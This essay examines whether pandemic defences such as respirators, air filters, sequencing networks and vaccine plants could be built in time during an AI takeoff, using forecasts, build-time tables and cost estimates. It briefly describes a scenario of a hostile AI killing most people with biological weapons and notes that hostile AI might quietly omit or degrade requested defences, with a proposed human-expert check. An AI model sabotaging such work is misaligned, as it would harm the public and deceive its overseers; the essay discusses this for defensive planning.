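The time saved would be smaller in a pandemic, because many developers work at once. If ten candidates each have an independent 16% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%. AI would then mainly reduce the money and factory space spent on failures. But failures are rarely independent. If every candidate targets the wrong part of the virus, they could all fail, so a model that identified the right target would be very valuable.

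### Robots and factories

Robots can run experiments overnight and test many conditions side by side, so a laboratory could learn more each week. Cells would still grow at the same speed, and somebody would have to build and install the robots. Robots would save the most time where researchers now wait for a free technician or work through a long series of small adjustments.

AI could monitor a vaccine factory for faults and plan its deliveries. Fault warnings would help only if managers acted on them, and Emergent BioSolutions lost its doses despite warnings from auditors. Better scheduling cannot make up for a missing filling line, although good forecasts might persuade a government to order one earlier.

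### Preparing every virus family at once

The most convincing part of the optimistic case is that AI would let researchers prepare for many viruses in parallel. The arenavirus work suggests that researchers could soon design antigens for every known virus family at little extra cost. Far more prototypes could then start trials, although none would finish them sooner.

The number of volunteers would be manageable. If each prototype vaccine needed 50 people in Phase 1 and 400 in Phase 2, testing one for each of the 25 virus families known to cause human disease would take 11,250 volunteers. Moderna's Phase 3 trial of its COVID-19 vaccine enrolled 30,420.

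Resources other than AI would run short first. High-security laboratories for animal studies were already too scarce during the Bundibugyo outbreak, and every prototype vaccine needs its own trial batches and assays. CEPI's US$3.6 billion plan covers nine of the 25 viral families and takes only some of their vaccines into human trials. Funders would have to pay for far more laboratory space and trial work before researchers could use AI to prepare vaccines for all 25.

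## Whether the defences can be finished during a takeoff of months

Much of the work on pandemic defences would take as long with AI as without it, because cells would still need time to grow and parliaments time to vote. This is a premise of the argument for starting the work before a takeoff.

1. At some point during a takeoff, AI makes it possible to cause a pandemic that today's defences could not contain. This is the *danger date*.
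2. Each defence takes time to build.
3. AI can shorten only part of that time.
4. For some defences, even the shortened build time is longer than the interval between the start of the takeoff and the danger date.

If the premises are true, people must start building those defences before the takeoff begins, though this may not apply to every defence. People would need to start a new factory beforehand, but a trial protocol takes weeks, so it could wait until the takeoff has begun.

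### When a takeoff might come

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Three months earlier, the group member with the shortest forecast had given only even odds of AI reaching that level before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

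Their main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but said this figure was very uncertain. It also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

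Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They use several methods to estimate from this when AI will replace the best researchers, and get dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Other forecasters expect a later date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of such AI in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. In ronbodkin's model (2026, *AI Takeoff*), the date depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at judging whether a good test result will matter in real use, a research skill that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. If AI improves at this as fast as it does at other research skills, the model predicts AI that beats top experts in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

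The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved back and forth during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Soon afterwards, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone planning defences around a single date would have had to revise the plan several times in a year.

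### How long a takeoff might last

Once AI can do AI research, it may improve its own software faster and faster. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. Forethought estimates that efficiency would improve tenfold 6 to 16 times before the software reached its limits. This is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate for AI training of about one tenfold improvement a year. Tom Davidson, who did the research, agreed in a discussion of the paper that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's.

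The AI Futures Project's earlier estimate had an even wider range. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a median of nine months to go from AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence, from July 2027 to April 2028. But its range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the partial speed-up rule also applies to AI research. It estimates that the AI 2027 scenario fits well over a century of human research into months by assuming that AI speeds up the work hundreds of times. Any step that stayed slow, such as a long training run, would limit the overall speed-up.

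For pandemic defences, progress in physical technology matters more than AI test scores. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) compares three views of how AI would affect that progress. In a fast takeoff, software improves enormously within months while physical technology barely changes, and then physical technology makes advances that would otherwise have taken centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI has to automate factories and chip production before progress can accelerate sharply, so the change takes years and people see it coming. Sceptics expect somewhat faster research but no takeoff.

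Cotra's fast takeoff is the most dangerous for biological hardening, because AI could give people dangerous knowledge in the early months, while factories and building sites still worked at their usual pace. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a much slower path, in which AI learns slowly and has to wait until about 2050 for industrial growth. Even on that path, an unexpected invention could start a fast takeoff at any time.

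### How well the premises hold up

The danger date may come before the takeoff. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued that AI companies' own tests were already a clear warning about models that help novices create known pathogens. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) warned that ordinary progress in biotechnology would spread dangerous abilities within a decade. If either is right, the case for starting early is stronger. But the trial of novices with mid-2025 models suggests that practical laboratory skill may remain a barrier, in which case the danger date could fall after a short takeoff had ended.

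A government in a hurry could probably build defences faster than the published times suggest, because most of those times come from projects that nobody was rushing. The US secured enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population in 15 months, and BioNTech converted the Marburg plant in six months, but both efforts followed a disaster. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences against the next threat. It is therefore optimistic to rely on governments to start hurrying on the first day of a takeoff, before anything has gone wrong.

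Waiting for the takeoff also requires recognising that it has begun. METR dated the change in Anthropic's pace to October 2025, but its report appeared 13 months later, in November 2026. A government that waited for evidence of that kind could miss a 12-month takeoff entirely. Mowshowitz replies that the companies had been describing the change for months and that observers should have believed them sooner. That may be true, but a finance ministry is unlikely to release billions of dollars based on an AI company's account of its own progress.

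### Whether defenders would have the strongest AI

Companies have their best models before anyone else does, so defenders could use those models first. The best-known version of this argument is in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He was answering a scenario in which a hostile AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can build that many factories by then, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

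Buterin estimates that better air quality would cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, devices that quickly tell people they are infected threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect about 0.8 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

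That result depends on small differences in the estimates. *Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimated a 68% reduction from clean air, which is closer to threefold. With that figure and Buterin's other two, each case would cause about 1.07 new cases, so the outbreak would still grow slowly. Two of the three measures also need technology that does not yet exist in a usable form.

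Buterin accepts that a biological attack by AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But imperfect defences might still deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, because the attack could partly fail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that power would already be too concentrated. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Davidson answered that six months matters little when new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. That is a good answer for attacks that need factories or armies, but a pandemic spreads by itself, and the defenders have to equip millions of buildings and people.

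Defenders also have to trust the AI they use. Abram Demski, another participant, said that hostile AI systems could fail to produce an important defence or produce a poor version of it. Davidson proposed a check in which an AI and a group of human experts each list the 50 most promising defences, and researchers investigate any good idea that the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. Defenders would not need to trust AI to use respirators that are already stockpiled.

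### Restricting access and adaptation buffers

Governments and companies could also delay the danger by keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. They could track advanced chips, secure model weights, and train models to refuse dangerous requests.

Toner supports some of these measures but argues that they cannot work indefinitely. The best model keeps getting more expensive to build, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice with a biological weapon requires a fixed level of ability, so controls would have to cover more people as that ability became cheaper. Nuclear weapons were easier to control, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*,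 because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Even so, enforcing those controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time from the first model with a dangerous ability until such models are widely available. During this time, society knows what is coming and can prepare. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease detection and developing drugs that work against many viruses, but notes that biosecurity specialists would make a better list. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of new models, and by testing early for particular dangers so that the warning comes sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had also argued that society should adapt to AI as well as try to control its abilities.

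The buffer moves the danger date to:

danger date = date of the first capable model + buffer

Suppose a company builds such a model in month 3 of a takeoff and the buffer lasts 18 months. The danger date is then month 21, which leaves time to make tens of millions of respirators. But the length of the buffer depends partly on the pace of AI progress. If progress were three times as fast and the buffer shrank in proportion, it would last only six months, and the danger date would be month 9.

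Competition could shorten the buffer further. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a developer that far behind published a capable model for anyone to download, the buffer would end then.

Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short if AI advanced very quickly, and does not offer it as a defence against AI systems that act on their own. The buffer is still useful to planners because it gives them a date to work towards. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model could tell the government how long it expects to remain the only company with that ability.

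Controls on physical materials may last longer than controls on models. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access to dangerous sequences more than a hundredfold. Screening would work whichever AI model a customer had used. Esvelt sees the delay from such controls as time to put the main defences in place: sequencing that can detect any spreading pathogen, reliable respirators for every essential worker, and germicidal light in buildings. The plan does not centre on vaccines, because Esvelt expects them to take months at best.

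### Whether AI-run industry could catch up

The assumption that AI shortens only part of the work would be wrong if AI also came to run the physical economy. Robots could build factories day and night, and those factories could make more robots. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development, and the classic one needs only software. Automated industry would have to start with today's machines and supply chains, so it would probably arrive later than software that can give dangerous advice.

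If industry accelerated early in a takeoff lasting several years, governments could wait longer before building factories or making respirators. A three-month takeoff driven by software alone would not give them this extra time. Faster industry also would not speed up an immune response or make building owners install new equipment. Works in Progress notes that researchers have known about the promise of far-UVC for a decade, but most buildings still do not have it.

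### Slowing AI development

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei, the company's CEO, said no safety incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks very substantial in a race this close.

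The delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities only very slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate a median postponement of two to three days, which is short because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for AI research would slow a takeoff more. Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a takeoff, it would delay AI able to replace the best researchers by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, the first delay would be about two months and the second 3.5 to 5 months.

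Equipping 50 million American workers with reusable respirators in a year would require factories to make 4.8 million a month. At that rate, they would make 320,000 to 480,000 during a delay of two to three days, and 17 to 24 million during a delay of 3.5 to 5 months. The longer delay would therefore be very useful, but only if the factories were already running.

Companies and forecasters disagree about how much to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, and believes it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. Buterin also favours slowing down, because a world with ten years to prepare is safer than one with three. A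 slowdown of many years would remove most of the time pressure on pandemic defences, but no government has agreed to one, so planners cannot count on it.

### Working back from the danger date

A planner can turn a guess about the danger date into a deadline for starting:

latest start = danger date − shortened build time − margin

The table includes a three-month margin for things that go wrong, which is roughly how long contamination stopped production at the Emergent BioSolutions plant. Large projects need a longer margin. BioNTech's Rwandan plant, for example, has run years behind its original schedule.

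The shortened build times are rough estimates for a government that is in a hurry, has the money and uses AI for planning and paperwork. The respirator estimate assumes AI halves the six months factories need to install equipment and get approval, and that output then reaches 4.8 million a month. The estimate for a national sequencing network assumes AI does a third of the work ten times faster, cutting two to three years to between 17 and 25 months. A new vaccine plant would take more than 16 months even if every stage matched the fastest on record, and the table lists 24 months to give technicians time to install and test the equipment. The Marburg conversion was already an emergency project, so AI saves only a month there.

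| Defence | Usual build time | Shortened build time | Latest start if danger comes on 1 January 2028 | Latest start if danger comes on 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved protocol for a vaccine trial | Months | 2 months | August 2027 | August 2029 |
| Converted vaccine plant | 6 months | 5 months | May 2027 | May 2029 |
| Reusable respirators for 16 million vital workers | 10 months | 7 months | March 2027 | March 2029 |
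| Air filters in a rich country's vital workplaces | About 12 months | 10 months | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| Reusable respirators for 50 million workers | 18 months | 15 months | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| National sequencing network | 24–36 months | 21 months | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| New vaccine plant | 39–49 months | 24 months | October 2025 | October 2027 |
| Prototype vaccines for most virus families | Well over 8 years | Over 36 months | Before October 2024 | Before October 2026 |
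| Far-UVC in most public buildings | 5–10 years for cheaper lamps | Over 36 months | Before October 2024 | Before October 2026 |

If the danger date is the start of 2028, the latest start date has already passed for the defences in the last five rows, and work on air filters has to begin now. If it is the start of 2030, there is still time for all but the last two. The estimate for prototype vaccines is the least certain, because it depends on how quickly funders expand high-security laboratories and whether researchers can find immune markers.

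The next table shows which defences people could finish if they waited for the takeoff before starting. It optimistically assumes that work starts on the first day of the takeoff, that the danger date is the last day, and that nothing goes wrong. "Partly" means the unfinished work would still give useful protection.

| Defence | 3-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
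| Approved protocol for a vaccine trial | Finishable | Finishable | Finishable |
| Converted vaccine plant | Too late | Finishable | Finishable |
| Reusable respirators for 16 million vital workers | Too late | Finishable | Finishable |
| Air filters in a rich country's vital workplaces | Partly | Finishable | Finishable |
| Reusable respirators for 50 million workers | Too late | Partly | Finishable |
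| National sequencing network | Partly | Partly | Finishable |
| New vaccine plant | Too late | Too late | Finishable |
| Prototype vaccines for most virus families | Too late | Partly | Partly |
| Far-UVC in most public buildings | Too late | Too late | Partly |

A three-month takeoff is shorter than the 100 Days Mission's response time, so the world would have to rely almost entirely on what it already had. Improvised filters would help, and existing sequencing laboratories could process more samples. Respirator factories would only just have finished installing their equipment.

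In 12 months, those factories could deliver about 43 million of the 58 million respirators needed to equip 50 million workers and provide spares. A converted vaccine plant would also be ready, but it would have nothing to make unless developers had a vaccine for the pathogen.

The danger date matters as much as the length of the takeoff. If it came halfway through the 12-month takeoff, only the trial protocol and the converted plant would be finished. The factories would by then have made about 14 million respirators, short of the 18.6 million needed even for the smaller group of workers. If the takeoff lasted 36 months and the danger came only at the end, the case for starting early would mostly disappear, except for prototype vaccines and far-UVC.

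### Starting too early and starting too late

An early start can waste money. Stored vaccine can expire unused, as most of the US stock of Jynneos did. A vaccine may also target the wrong virus. Waiting can bring better products, such as a US$10 respirator or an antigen that AI designs in hours.

Political support can also expire. Funding for the CDC's genomic surveillance has more than halved, and BioNTech is closing the Marburg plant. If a government builds a network during a scare and the danger comes five years later than expected, the network may no longer be running. Smaller, steady funding would be safer than a large programme that the next government cancels.

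These losses are much larger for some defences than for others. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that keeping reusable respirators for 50 million workers costs US$150 million a year, so having them five years early would cost US$750 million. Pandemics cost the world about a thousand times as much, US$700 billion, in an average year, according to Glennerster and colleagues. Keeping enough vaccine factories ready to supply the world would cost US$5 billion a year after construction, so having them ready five years early would cost US$25 billion.

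Whether to pay for another year of readiness depends on the chance that the defence is needed in that year. It is worthwhile if:

chance of a severe pandemic that year × losses the defence would prevent > cost of the extra year

If the chance of a pandemic is 1%, spending US$150 million on respirators is justified when they would prevent more than US$15 billion of losses. A pandemic that kept 50 million essential workers at home would cost far more than that. The case for a vaccine against a single virus is weaker, because the chance that this virus causes the pandemic is much smaller.

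Starting too late is harder to correct. A government that begins a two-year project a year late cannot recover that year by spending more, and in a takeoff it would be competing with other governments for the same filter fabric, laboratory space and technicians.

### What to begin first

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Reusable respirators meet this test best. They work against almost any airborne pathogen and keep for years, and even a partial stock protects the most important workers. A government could order enough for 16 million vital workers immediately, then keep the factories running until it had covered the rest. Air filters for those workers' buildings should come next, because they are useful every winter even without a pandemic.

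Human trials of prototype vaccines also need to begin now, because they involve the waiting that AI is least able to remove and because their results stay useful far longer than stored doses do. A developer that learns the right dose for one member of a virus family in 2027 can still use that knowledge in 2035. The laboratories that run the animal studies are scarce, so funders would first have to expand them.

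Sequencing can grow in stages. SecureBio's laboratories have spare capacity, so extra money would quickly produce more data. In the same months, health departments could agree on who acts on an alert. For vaccine production, the urgent task is to find plants that could be converted and sign contracts with their owners before more plants close.
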